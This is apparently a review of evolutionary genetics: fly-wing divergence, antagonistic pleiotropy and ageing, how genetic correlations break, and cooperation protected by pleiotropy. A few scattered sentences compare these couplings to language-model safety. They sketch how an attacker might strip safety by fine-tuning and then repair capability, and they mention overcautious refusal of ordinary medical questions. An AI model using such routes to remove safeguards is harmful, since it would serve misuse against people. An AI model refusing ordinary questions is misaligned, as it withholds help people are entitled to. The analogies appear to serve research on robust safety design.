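If altered traits tend to revert, we might expect living species to differ mainly in the directions where change is easy. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, found this pattern, and its strength surprised them. They located 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings, and described each wing by its size and 20 independent dimensions of shape. They compared the variation that new mutations produce in *Drosophila melanogaster* with the G-matrix of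 a wild population of that species and with the differences among 112 species in the fruit-fly family.

All three had nearly the same pattern. Species have diverged more in directions where mutation creates more variation. Mutational variation accounted for 92% of the differences between directions in the rate of divergence, and the G-matrix accounted for 91%.

This is weaker evidence that genetics has steered evolution than it looks, because fly wings have changed so little. A population that can evolve easily in some direction should have moved far in it after 40 million years, but fly wings have diverged at less than one ten-thousandth of the rate that Houle and colleagues expected from mutation and chance alone. A million years of evolution has produced only half as much variance among species as the genetic variance within a single population. Artificial selection can produce more change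 than that in tens of generations.

Correlations among the wing traits themselves cannot explain why the wing evolved so slowly. Houle and colleagues calculated conditional evolvability, which counts only the variation left when the other measured traits stay fixed, and the expected rate fell only about tenfold. Unmeasured side effects might explain the rest, if the great majority of mutations that alter the wing also harm something else. But the match between mutation and divergence would then survive only if harmful mutations had the same pattern of effects on the wing as useful ones, and Houle and colleagues consider it implausible that they do.

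Lizards give a similar result without the extreme slowness. *Anolis* lizards in the West Indies have repeatedly evolved long legs for life low on tree trunks and short legs for life in the crowns. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*, bred seven species in the laboratory and X-rayed 2,904 young from 512 mothers to estimate a G-matrix for eight bone measurements in each species. The main direction in which the species differ, after correcting for body size, lined up with a direction in which all seven have plenty of genetic variance. The species' lineages separated 20 to 40 million years ago, and McGlothlin and colleagues say the match has lasted about ten times longer than earlier work predicted.

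### Constraint, or selection in the same direction?

A match between G and the differences among species does not show which caused which. Different leg lengths suit tree trunks and tree crowns, so natural selection would have made the lizards diverge in leg length even if every trait had been equally free to change. Selection can also reshape G. If it keeps favouring particular combinations of traits, the gene versions that produce them become common, and G comes to align with the direction of selection. McGlothlin and colleagues accept that this explanation fits their results as well as constraint does.

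There is good evidence that G can change quickly. In the mustard plants, three generations of selection for height cut the genetic variance of height from about 23 to 2.8 square centimetres. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* describes how the covariance between flower number and leaf area per unit of mass reversed in male white campion, *Silene latifolia*. In the computer simulations of *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, populations whose ideal trait values moved together evolved far more positive covariances than populations whose ideal values moved independently, with covariances about 19 times higher in asexual populations.

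In the lizards, G had also changed between species, but mainly in how much variation lay along the direction they already shared. Selection may have maintained that direction, or development may make it hard to change. Comparing more species would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same match.

Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the wing comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years, and again found the match. They also tested directly for the hidden costs in 71 genetic lines of the small fly *Sepsis punctum*. They found no sign that lines with unusual wing shapes grew more slowly, died younger or had fewer offspring, though they acknowledge that their experiment could have missed small costs. They lean towards correlational selection as the explanation, in which certain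 combinations of wing traits work well together and selection has gradually shaped development to produce them.

A larger experiment has since found the effect Rohner and Berger were looking for. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) let fruit flies compete for mates in vials and counted 91,632 offspring from 2,110 parents. Flies whose wings were further from the average shape left fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times stronger in males than in females. Rohner and Berger may have missed it because they did not measure how males fared in competition.

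Brändén and De Lisle think that gene versions that distort the wing probably also do harm elsewhere in the body, as in the experiment on the L2 vein, and that this harm was the problem rather than the wings themselves. Their flies had lived in the laboratory for more than 500 generations and had little need to fly well in a vial. Flies that lacked a cross-vein, a gross defect, bred about as successfully as normal ones, although there were only 29 of them. The evidence is not conclusive. Male fruit flies court females by vibrating their wings, so a stronger effect in males could also mean that wing shape matters in courtship.

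They then asked whether selection of this strength could keep wing shape nearly constant for tens of millions of years. It could, but only if each species had an effective breeding population of around 140 flies, or at most about 5,000. Some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. Their model also implies that a species should lose the traces of its ancestors' wing shape within several thousand generations, but related species still have similar wings. Hidden costs can therefore explain why wings change slowly, but this simple model does not reproduce the whole history or explain why some aspects of wing shape vary more than others.

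Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes an explanation that requires even less selection. In Cai's simulations, selection acts on wing size alone, and 24 shape traits change only because mutations affect them together with size. Twenty populations evolved separately for 20,000 generations, each with an ideal size that moved at its own pace. The shape traits still diverged most in the directions where mutation creates the most variation, as in real flies, but about a hundred times more slowly than without selection. Real wings diverge more slowly still, by a factor of more than ten thousand. The simulations also reproduced the directions of divergence when selection acted on a shape trait instead, so this match cannot show that size is the trait that matters. Better evidence for size is that real flies have unusually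 little genetic variation in size given how much mutation supplies, as we would expect if selection keeps removing it.

In these simulations, the shape traits had ample genetic variation and were under no direct selection, but strong selection on size, which shared their genes, slowed their divergence. When Cai made selection on size ten times weaker, the shape traits diverged roughly a hundred times faster, almost as fast as with no selection at all.

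## Does antagonistic pleiotropy keep costly effects in place?

In antagonistic pleiotropy, a gene variant helps an animal's fitness (success in leaving offspring) through one trait and harms it through another. The variant can persist if it does enough good. Antagonistic pleiotropy is a leading explanation for why animals age. To an attacker, safety coupled to capability would be a similar drawback.

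### Why natural selection tolerates ageing

Ageing is puzzling because an animal that stayed vigorous would leave more offspring than one that declined. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, argued that it is a side effect of genes that help the young. Even an animal that never aged could starve or meet a predator, so fewer animals reach each later age. A harm that begins late in life therefore affects only the small share of expected reproduction that remains. Williams weighted each effect of a gene by that share:

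W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) ...

Here *W* is the fitness of animals with the gene variant relative to those without it, *m* is the size of each effect, and *p* is the proportion of expected lifetime reproduction that the effect applies to.

Suppose a new variant makes an insect lay 10% more eggs during the weeks that produce half its expected offspring, a gain of 5%. The variant also halves the insect's chance of surviving past an age when only 6% of its expected reproduction remains, a loss of 3%. Then W = 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, so the variant spreads despite the deaths it causes late in life. If parents passed it on to all their young, it would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 500 generations.

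If another variant then arises with the same gain and no loss, it is 3.1% fitter than the first and takes only about 300 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. Its whole advantage comes from avoiding the harm, so the more harmful the side effect, the stronger the selection for any variant that lacks it.

The harm lasts only until such a variant arises and spreads, which may take a long time. Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are rare, and even one with a 3.1% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading. If a suitable mutation occurred once every 1,000 generations, the first one to spread would take about 17,000 generations on average to appear.

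Williams expected other genes to reduce the harm gradually. He imagined a mutation that helps young animals build bone but later hardens their arteries. Once the mutation was common, selection would favour any gene that suppressed this damage. But each improvement leaves less to gain. A gene that cut the loss from 3% to 1.5% would have an advantage of about 1.5%, while one that then halved the remaining loss would have an advantage of only 0.8%. Williams therefore described ageing as a set of side effects "only partly expurgated by further selection".

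The outcome also depends on how much reproduction comes late. If 30% of the insect's expected offspring came after the dangerous age, halving survival at that age would reduce its expected offspring by 15%, and the variant would disappear. Animals that face fewer dangers as adults should therefore age more slowly. As evidence, Williams pointed out that birds, which can fly away from predators, live longer than mammals of similar size. In a list of 45 bird species, the only two that could not fly, the ostrich and the emu, were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans, although large animals usually live longer.

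### Keeping two variants is harder

In the insect example, the harmful variant replaces the original completely. Biologists have also proposed that antagonistic pleiotropy keeps two variants in a population indefinitely, one better for early reproduction and the other for later survival. This would help explain why animals differ genetically in traits that matter to fitness, but it requires much narrower conditions than complete replacement does.

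Most animals carry two copies of each gene. *A century of theories of balancing selection* (Ruzicka, Zwoinska and colleagues, 2026) explains that antagonistic pleiotropy can maintain two variants of a gene only if animals with one copy of each are the fittest overall. A rare variant then occurs mostly in these animals, so it becomes more common.

To see how demanding this is, count the original variant's weaker early reproduction as a cost of 5%, and the new variant's poorer late survival as a cost of 3%. An animal with two copies of a variant pays its full cost. The result then depends on how much of each cost a mixed animal pays:

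| Share of each cost in mixed animals | Fitness with two original copies | Fitness with one of each | Fitness with two new copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.970 | The new variant takes over |
| A quarter | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Both variants persist |

If animals with one copy of each variant have half of each fitness loss, both variants persist only when the late loss is between about 4.9% and 5.1%, almost exactly equal to the early loss. If they have a quarter of each, both variants persist when the late loss is anywhere between 1.7% and 15%. Geneticists call the second case a dominance reversal, because each variant mostly determines the trait where it is the better variant.

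Curtsinger, Service and Prout (1994), in *Antagonistic Pleiotropy, Reversal of Dominance, and Genetic-Polymorphism*, found that maintaining two variants often requires a reversal of dominance, especially when selection is weak. They reviewed the biochemistry of dominance and concluded that such reversals are probably uncommon. Hedrick (1999), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy and genetic polymorphism*, added that inbreeding and small populations make the conditions for maintaining both variants even stricter.

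*Characterizing the detectable and invisible fractions of genomic loci under balancing selection* (Brandt, Andrés and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how often the conditions hold. If the fitness losses are random and average 1%, fewer than 1% of pairs keep both variants when animals with one copy of each suffer half of each loss. When those animals suffer a quarter of each loss, two-thirds of pairs keep both. Chance can still eliminate a variant that selection favours when it is rare. With an effective breeding population of 2,000 and no dominance reversal, even fitness losses of about 5% each do not reliably keep both variants.

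Brud and Guerrero (2026) dispute this pessimism in *The geometry of dominance shows broad potential for stable polymorphism*. They argue that the strict conditions come from a special case, in which dominance is the same for every trait. In the insect example, suppose mixed animals have a fifth of the early fitness loss and three-fifths of the late one. The new variant is then partly dominant for both traits, so there is no dominance reversal, but the mixed animals have a fitness of 0.972 and both variants persist. Brud and Guerrero show that many such combinations are possible, though how often real genes have them is a separate question.

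Some natural cases are convincing. Brandt and colleagues cite a gene in Soay sheep that affects horn size and creates a trade-off between survival and mating success. *Balancing selection via life-history trade-offs maintains an inversion polymorphism* describes a similar trade-off in a seaweed fly, involving a stretch of chromosome that is reversed in some flies.

Organisms with only one copy of each gene can't carry two variants of it at once, and Ruzicka and colleagues conclude that antagonistic pleiotropy cannot maintain both variants in their populations. A language model likewise has only one set of weights, so fine-tuning is better compared to a variant that spreads through a whole population despite a harmful effect and stays until a better variant replaces it.

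### Early children and shorter lives

Evidence for Williams's theory in humans comes from the UK Biobank, a database of about half a million volunteers. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, analysed 276,406 of them. They also examined published genetic correlations between the volunteers' reproduction and their parents' age at death, which was used in place of the volunteers' own lifespan because most were still alive. For earlier first sex, earlier first birth and more children fathered, the correlations with parental lifespan ranged from −0.29 to −0.80. By Lande's equation, even the strongest of these would slow separate change in lifespan but not stop it.

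Long and Zhang then gave each volunteer a genetic score for early first birth, adding up the small effects of many variants. People in the top third had an estimated 80.0% chance of surviving from age 40 to 76, compared with 83.9% in the bottom third. Higher scores were still associated with lower survival among people with the same number of children, so having more children cannot fully explain the relationship.

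Of 583 variants linked to reproduction, 98 had opposite effects on reproduction and survival, while 25 affected both in the same direction. Among random variants, the split was about even. The excess of opposite effects supports Williams's theory, but the 25 exceptions show that a variant can improve reproduction without reducing survival.

The theory also requires selection to favour the harmful variants. In 12 of the 98, the version that helps reproduction was significantly more common among people born in the late 1960s than among those born in the early 1940s, and in two it was rarer. Six of these changes, all increases, passed a further test for chance.

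Austad and Hoffman (2019), in *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans*, caution that human evidence of this kind is almost inevitably correlational. Long and Zhang themselves suggest that a variant might shorten people's education, which could lead them to have children earlier and die younger. That coupling would depend on social conditions, so changes in schools or working conditions could weaken it without any change in the gene. Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025), in *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, also linked early puberty and childbirth in women to faster ageing.

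### Flies that seemed to escape the trade-off

Williams predicted that breeding animals for long life would make them less vigorous when young. *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution* (Phelan, Archer and colleagues, 2003) describes a long-running test that began in 1980 with ten populations of fruit flies from one stock. In five populations, experimenters collected eggs for the next generation after 14 days. In the other five, they gradually delayed collection until each generation lasted 70 days. The late-breeding flies evolved an average lifespan of 60 to 80 days, compared with about 25 to 45 days for the early breeders.

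At first, the late breeders laid fewer eggs when young, as Williams had predicted. But over ten years of selection they caught up with the early breeders and then overtook them, so long life no longer seemed to reduce early reproduction.

But the two sets of populations had also lived under different conditions and had adapted to them. When the experimenters measured early egg-laying under conditions like those of each set, whether the trade-off appeared depended on which conditions they used, so it isn't clear that the late breeders were free of it.

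Other fly experiments give conflicting results on how tightly lifespan and early egg-laying are coupled. *Pleiotropy and life history evolution in Drosophila melanogaster* (Khazaeli and Curtsinger, 2013) reports that the negative correlation between the two traits breaks down. In one related set of flies, the genetic correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and some "superflies" both lived long and laid many eggs early. Such flies should not exist if single genes always caused both long life and low early fertility. But Remolina and colleagues (2012) still found the negative correlation among selected populations.

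### Costs that appear only under stress

Experiments on single genes make it easier to identify what causes a harmful effect. In *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, Austad and Hoffman (2018) report that biologists have found hundreds of genes whose activity they can alter to lengthen life in the laboratory. They conclude that trade-offs between longer life and early fitness are common and perhaps universal.

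*Quantitative and Molecular Genetic Analyses of Mutations Increasing Drosophila Life Span* describes fly lines in which an inserted piece of DNA lengthened life. Every line had at least one defect, such as poor climbing, slow recovery from cold or low resistance to starvation. This is weaker evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy than it seems, because random insertions often damage something, and testing several traits is likely to reveal the damage. The important comparison is with insertions that do not lengthen life.

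Some harmful effects are easy to miss because they depend on the environment. Flies with mutations in a gene called *Indy* live longer, but they lay fewer eggs if their diet is restricted in adulthood. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, long-lived mutants of the gene *age-1* compete equally well with normal worms when food is plentiful, but are outcompeted when it periodically runs out. An experimenter who always fed the worms well would conclude that their longer life had no drawback.

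The opposite can happen when the environment becomes safer. Long and Zhang note that people now live long enough to suffer harmful effects that would rarely have mattered when lives were shorter. The gene may affect the body just as it did before, but more people reach the age at which the harm begins.

Similarly, a model that has lost its safety might keep its score on short exam questions but do worse on long programming tasks, so testing it only on the exam would miss the coupling.

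Phelan and colleagues checked whether test conditions could explain why another relationship between traits appeared to break down in flies. Long life and resistance to stress had previously evolved together, but this relationship broke down in populations bred for extreme resistance. In one set of populations, the average time to starvation rose from 65 hours to more than nine days over 105 generations. They measured lifespan again with the vials on their sides, so that flies were less likely to get stuck in soft food, and in a separate test they moved the flies to fresh vials every day. Lifespan rose by an average of 15% in the first test and fell by 4% to 8% in the second. But the size of the change did not differ significantly between populations with different breeding histories, so these test conditions could not explain the breakdown.

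## How does continued selection break a genetic coupling?

Lande's equation takes the G-matrix as given and predicts how much it will slow a breeder. But the G-matrix only summarises the gene variants in a population. Selection changes how common those variants are and mutation supplies new ones, so the matrix changes if the breeder continues for long enough. Biologists have documented five ways in which coupled traits become uncoupled, some of which can take a few generations and others millions of years.

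### Recombination between linked genes

Linkage is usually the easiest coupling to break, because a recombination swap occasionally falls between the two genes. A breeder then only has to find offspring that inherit the new combination. Even without selection, the association between the genes halves in about 69 generations if 1% of eggs and sperm carry a swap between them, and in about 690 if 0.1% do.

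The search goes much faster if breeders can see where the swaps occurred. Tomato breeders had brought in a gene for virus resistance from a wild species, then crossed the offspring with cultivated plants over many generations to get rid of the other wild genes. In 1989, Nevin Young and Steven Tanksley found that one of the resulting varieties still carried an entire chromosome arm from the wild species. They estimated that breeders who used genetic markers to choose plants with swaps close to the resistance gene could achieve in two generations what would otherwise take about 100.

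Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, found that linked genes couple traits only weakly, even when recombination never separates the genes. They simulated populations of 5,000 for 50,000 generations, with selection favouring individuals whose two traits matched. Mutations occurred once per 100,000 gene copies per generation. When 120 genes each affected both traits, the genetic correlation reached about 0.61. It was only 0.03 when these were replaced by 120 fully linked pairs of genes, with each gene affecting one trait. A single mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change both traits in a matching way, whereas a linked pair needs two mutations. The difference nearly disappeared when mutations were 100 times more frequent, but Chebib and Guillaume think strong genetic correlations in nature are more likely to come from pleiotropy.

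### Variants that affect only one trait

A mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change just one of the traits the gene affects. Many genes have several switches, stretches of DNA that turn the gene on in different parts of the body. A mutation in one switch changes the gene's effect in that part of the body and leaves its other effects alone. If selection favours a change in one trait and penalises changes in the others, such mutations spread while those with side effects disappear.

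Marine three-spined sticklebacks have spines on the pelvis, but many lake populations have lost them. The gene *Pitx1* helps build the pelvis, jaw and pituitary gland, and mice without it die around birth. In many of the spineless populations, the gene is intact but the fish have lost the switch that turns it on in the pelvis. These lakes formed as the last ice age ended, so the change took thousands of generations at most. Coupled traits can separate much faster if suitable variants are already present, as with the butterfly eyespots whose sizes diverged within ten generations.

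Variants with limited side effects seem to be common. In *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020) measured 167 features of cell shape in 374 yeast strains bred from two wild parents. They found 41 regions of DNA that affected these features. Half affected five features or fewer, although one affected 73. These counts may be too low, because the experiment could have missed small effects.

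### Genes that adjust the coupling

A variant's side effects also depend on the animal's other genes. In *Constraints Evolve*, Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) describe a butterfly mutation that changes the eyespots on both pairs of wings or only on the forewings, depending on which variant of a second gene is present. In mice, geneticists have found many genes that alter how strongly traits, such as the lengths of different limb bones, vary together.

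Their 2011 model showed how selection could act on such a gene even if it had no effect on the average of either trait. Animals with a variant that loosens the coupling produce a wider range of trait combinations. If selection favours one of the new combinations, animals with that combination tend to carry the loosening variant too, so both spread. In the model, the correlation shrinks towards zero when selection pushes one trait in a single direction and holds the other near a middle value. A breeder applies this kind of selection when trying to produce lighter mice without changing their leg length. When selection pushes both traits upwards, the model predicts that a positive correlation will become stronger.

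Plant breeders have used this mechanism deliberately. A maize mutation called *opaque-2* doubles the amount of lysine, a nutrient scarce in ordinary maize, in the main part of the kernel. It also makes the kernels soft and vulnerable to insects. Breeders found variants of other genes, already present in maize, that suppressed these defects. They combined these variants in *opaque-2* plants, producing hard kernels that kept the extra lysine. The work began in the 1960s and took about two decades.

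### Two copies of one gene

Sometimes a gene has two functions and no single version can do both well. If an error in copying DNA duplicates the gene, mutations can improve each copy for a different function without harming the other function.

*Polyploidy and the Evolution of Complex Traits* describes a case that Hittinger and Carroll studied in 2007. In the yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, one gene makes a protein that both helps to digest the sugar galactose and detects it. If the protein were only needed for digestion, the cell would waste the least by shutting the gene down almost completely whenever there is no galactose. But it would then have too little of the protein to detect the sugar when it arrived. Baker's yeast has two copies of the gene. *GAL1* handles digestion and can be shut down almost completely, while *GAL3* handles detection.

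*The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* reports evidence of a real conflict between the digestive and detecting functions in *K. lactis*. When Hittinger and Carroll raised the activity of the digestive function, fitness increased, but raising the activity of the detecting function reduced it. Duplicate genes can also divide up their functions by chance, so tests like this are needed to show that there was a conflict. In *Reconstruction of Ancestral Metabolic Enzymes*, researchers rebuilt ancient yeast enzymes and found that the original enzyme had several functions that were hard to improve together. Des Marais and Rausher (2008) studied a plant gene involved in making flower pigments. According to *The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics of evolutionary conflicts*, this gene duplicated twice, and selection then improved functions that the original gene had combined.

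The division of labour can take a very long time. The two yeast genes are roughly 100 million years old, yet *Ongoing resolution of duplicate gene functions* found that the detector protein in a close relative of baker's yeast can still digest galactose if the cell makes enough of it. The process can be much faster in bacteria under strong selection. In a 2012 experiment with *Salmonella*, a gene with two weak functions multiplied, and the copies specialised in fewer than 3,000 generations.

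### Repairing the damage afterwards

A population can also evolve a trait with a harmful side effect and reduce that side effect later. Biologists call this compensatory evolution, and antibiotic resistance is the standard example. Streptomycin kills bacteria by interfering with the machinery that makes their proteins. Some mutations in a gene called *rpsL* change this machinery so that the drug no longer works, but they also slow the bacteria's growth. The mutants still take over while the drug is present. Selection then favours any further mutation that restores growth without removing resistance.

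Schrag, Perrot and Levin (1997) studied two such mutations in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which reduced fitness by 14% and 18% per generation without the drug. Within a few hundred generations, mutations in other genes restored much of the lost fitness, and the bacteria remained resistant. Schrag and colleagues then put the original, drug-sensitive version of *rpsL* back into the recovered bacteria. This reduced fitness by 4% to 30% per generation, because the other genes had adapted to the resistant version. The fly-wing slopes moved back towards their original values when selection stopped, but selection would tend to keep these bacteria resistant even without the drug.

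Someone attacking a language model could likewise remove its safety first and repair the lost capability afterwards.

### Why predicted side effects soon go wrong

Selection can quickly change a genetic correlation, even without new mutations. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, explained why covariances often shift by a larger proportion than variances. Every gene that affects a trait adds to its variance. But genes' contributions to the covariance between two traits partly cancel, because a gene that moves both traits in the same direction adds to it, while one that moves them in opposite directions subtracts from it.

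Suppose leg length and weight each have a variance of 1. Genes that move both traits in the same direction contribute 0.7 of each variance, and genes that move them in opposite directions contribute 0.3, so the covariance is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Selection for lighter mice with unchanged leg length favours variants that reduce weight and lengthen legs. If these variants rise from 10% to about 24% of gene copies, the opposite-direction genes' contribution to each variance doubles to 0.6. If the other genes stay the same, each variance rises by 30%, to 1.3, while the covariance falls by 75%, to 0.1. The correlation therefore drops from 0.4 to 0.08.

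A strong correlation is more stable. If it started at 0.8, with contributions of 0.9 and 0.1, the same doubling would raise the variances by 10% and reduce the covariance by 12.5%.

Bohren and colleagues simulated nine generations of selection, using one gene for each possible pattern of effects. In one run the two traits began with a positive covariance, so selecting for higher values of either one should have raised the other by the same amount. Selection on the second trait raised the first by 0.38 standard deviations, but selection on the first lowered the second by 0.39. Such differences would take longer to develop if many genes of small effect were involved.

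They also cite an experiment in which Falconer selected mice for growth on either a rich or a poor diet. Growth on each diet can be treated as a separate trait, and selection on either trait should give the same estimate of the correlation between them. The estimates agreed over the first four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65, but were 1.25 and −0.02 over the next nine. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the original G-matrix could no longer have predicted the response to selection well.

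Some predictions have been more accurate. Bohren and colleagues mention a fruit fly experiment in which the original correlation between wing and thorax length predicted the responses to selection well. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (Mallard, Afonso and colleagues, 2023) followed six traits in a roundworm for 50 generations in a new environment. Selection measured in the ancestors predicted the overall direction of evolution, though some individual traits moved against the direction of selection.

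### Where the correlation settles

If selection holds two traits near fixed ideals for long enough, their genetic correlation approaches a stable value. Chantepie and Chevin (2020), in *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?*, show that in a large population this value is a compromise between the correlation that new mutations produce, *r*ₘ, and the correlation that selection favours, *r*ₛ. When both traits mutate equally and face equally strong selection, the formula is:

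r = (rₛ√(1 − rₘ²) + rₘ√(1 − rₛ²)) / (√(1 − rₘ²) + √(1 − rₛ²))

If mutations produce a correlation of 0.8 between two traits, the genetic correlation settles at 0.5 when selection acts on each trait separately (*r*ₛ = 0) and at zero when selection favours a correlation of −0.8.

The formula does not include the overall strength of selection, so stronger selection on both traits reduces their genetic variation but not their correlation. Strength does matter in small populations, because gene frequencies there also change by chance. In simulations with 150 to 600 breeding individuals, weak selection left the correlation closer to the one that mutation produces. A coupling that comes from mutation should therefore be hardest to loosen in a small population under weak selection. These results describe the correlation after a very long time, not how quickly it gets there. *r*ₘ can also evolve,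 and Jones (2007) found that its evolution tends to make the G-matrix more stable.

### What decides whether a coupling breaks

All of these mechanisms need variants that separate the traits. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found that some features of yeast cells vary together even when the cells are genetically identical, because one feature influences the other or both depend on the same process. For example, geometry partly couples a cell's circumference and area. Changing such a coupling requires mutations that alter the process itself, and there may be few of them.

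When suitable mutations are possible but rare, the time until one spreads depends largely on population size. Suppose one arises in every 10 million gene copies per generation and, like the harmless variant in the insect example, has about a 6% chance of spreading. The first one that goes on to spread would appear after about 8,000 generations on average in a population of 10,000 animals, and after about 80 in a population of a million. A breeder who selects among a few hundred animals for ten generations is mostly testing the variants already present. The butterfly experiment on eyespot colour therefore showed that this coupling is hard to break quickly, but not that it would survive thousands of generations of selection.

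Harmful intermediate steps can make the wait far longer. Chebib and Guillaume point out that if a particular DNA change has a probability of 1 in 100 million, two such changes together have a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. In a population of 10 billion bacteria, the single change would occur about 100 times per generation, and both together about once in a million generations. If the first change is harmless or useful by itself, the population can acquire the two one after the other. Streptomycin makes the first change useful, since resistant bacteria survive the drug despite growing slowly and have time to acquire the repair.

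Finally, selection has to favour the separated combination. A breeder who wants light mice and ignores their legs gives no advantage to a variant that keeps the legs long. Selection that favours matching traits can even create a coupling. In Chebib and Guillaume's simulations, mutations in the pleiotropic genes did not tend to move the two traits in the same direction. Strong selection for matching values produced a correlation of 0.61, while very weak selection for them produced only about 0.04. Such a coupling can last even though mutations that separate the traits keep arising, because selection removes them.

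## Can pleiotropy protect a trait that selection would otherwise remove?

So far, this report has treated couplings as an obstacle for breeders who want to separate two traits. A developer who couples safety to capability wants the two to be hard to separate, because that might protect refusals from an attacker who tries to remove them. The closest natural case is cooperation among microbes. Some cells do work that benefits their neighbours, and cells that stop doing it can grow faster. In a few species, the gene or control system behind this work also controls something each cell needs for itself, so a cell that stops cooperating loses that too.

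### Cooperation and cheats

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, can feed on proteins by releasing enzymes that cut them up outside the cell. Any nearby cell can absorb the fragments, whether or not it made the enzymes. Biologists call a shared product like this a public good, and a cell that uses it without helping to make it a cheat. Cheats outgrow the cells around them because they don't use resources to make the enzymes, but a population with too many cheats can collapse for lack of enzymes.

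The usual explanation for why cooperation survives is kin selection. Bacteria multiply by dividing, so a cell's neighbours are often close relatives that carry the same gene for making the enzyme, and much of the benefit goes to copies of that gene. Dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, use a simple model of this. *N* cells share a patch. Making the public good costs a cell *c* and produces a total benefit *b*, which all the cells on the patch share equally. Selection favours cooperation when:

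r(N − 1)b/N + b/N − c > 0

*r* is relatedness, which is 0 when neighbours are no more alike than cells picked at random and 1 when they are genetically identical. The first term is the benefit to the other cells, weighted by relatedness. The rest is the producer's own share of the benefit minus its cost. This is a version of Hamilton's rule.

Suppose ten cells share a patch, and a producer loses *c* = 0.1 in fitness to create a benefit of *b* = 0.5, split equally among all ten. The producer gets back 0.05, so its net loss is 0.05, and the other nine cells gain 0.45 between them. Cooperation therefore spreads if the producer's relatedness to those nine is above 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. Below that, cheats take over unless something else stops them, and several biologists have proposed that pleiotropy could.

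### Two natural couplings

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells, which gather into a group when food runs out. Some of the cells then die to form a stalk that holds up the others, which become spores. Only the spores reproduce, so a cell that did not respond to the signal to join the stalk should leave more offspring.

*Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation* (Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2004) identified a gene, *dimA*, that cells need to receive this signal. Cells without *dimA* avoid becoming stalk, but when mixed with normal cells, they also fail to become spores. They lose more than they gain, so breaking this gene is a poor way to cheat.

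In *P. aeruginosa*, a control system called quorum sensing couples public goods to a private one. The cells release signal molecules, which build up as the population becomes denser. A protein called LasR detects one of these signals and, once enough has built up, switches on dozens of genes. Some of these genes encode public goods, such as the enzymes that digest protein. Another encodes Nuh, an enzyme that stays in the cell and allows it to feed on adenosine. Nuh is a private good because its benefit goes mainly to the cell that makes it.

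*Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic incentives to cooperate* (Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg, 2012) showed that private goods controlled by quorum sensing can limit the spread of cheats. When *P. aeruginosa* grows on the milk protein casein alone, mutants without a working LasR become a substantial part of the population within 10 to 20 days. None emerged in 30 days, or about 200 generations, when the bacteria grew on both casein and adenosine. A mutant could still live on protein that its neighbours had digested, but it couldn't use the adenosine.

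### An unbreakable link protects anything

To add the coupling to their model, dos Santos and colleagues assumed that a cell without the private trait loses an amount *d* of its reproduction. If cells must have both traits or neither, giving up cooperation now costs *d* as well, so selection favours cooperation when:

r(N − 1)b/N + b/N − c + d > 0

In the example, a *d* of 0.04 lowers the relatedness needed for cooperation from 0.11 to about 0.02. If *d* is more than 0.05, selection favors cooperation even among unrelated cells. If the private trait is essential, cheats leave no offspring, so they can never take over.

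The formula also works when *b* is negative. Suppose a cell makes a toxin that harms every cell on the patch by 0.05, including itself, so *b* = −0.5. Making the toxin reduces the cell's fitness by another 0.1. With relatedness at 0.5, the harm to relatives counts for 0.225, so the total loss, including the cell's 0.05 harm to itself, is 0.375. Selection would normally remove such a trait quickly, but would favour it if an unbreakable link tied it to a private trait worth 0.4. Dos Santos and colleagues therefore conclude that a fixed link protects whatever trait it ties to the private one, whether or not that trait is cooperative.

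The same would be true of an unbreakable coupling in a language model. If safety training also taught the model to refuse ordinary medical questions, and the coupling covered those refusals, the developer would find them as hard to remove as an attacker would.

### When mutation can cut the link

Dos Santos and colleagues then let the coupling itself evolve. They simulated 100 patches, each starting with 10 cells, and set relatedness by varying how many of those cells came from the same parent. The cells multiplied for 10 generations, with a mutation in one of every 1,000 offspring. Then all the cells mixed, and a sample colonised new patches. Each run lasted 100,000 generations, and the team did 16 runs for every combination of settings. Cells without the private trait could not reproduce, which gave the coupling its best chance of working.

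When the only possible mutation removed both traits together, cheats never took over, however low the relatedness. But when mutations could also break or create the link between the traits, cooperation survived only where selection already favoured it under Hamilton's rule. The result was much the same when mutations were 10 or 100 times more likely to destroy a function than to create one.

The cheats evolved in two steps. One mutation gave the two traits separate controls without changing the cells' behaviour, so observing that behaviour would not have revealed it. A second mutation then stopped production of the public good but left the private trait working. Fine-tuning could similarly separate a model's safety from its skills before the model started complying with harmful requests.

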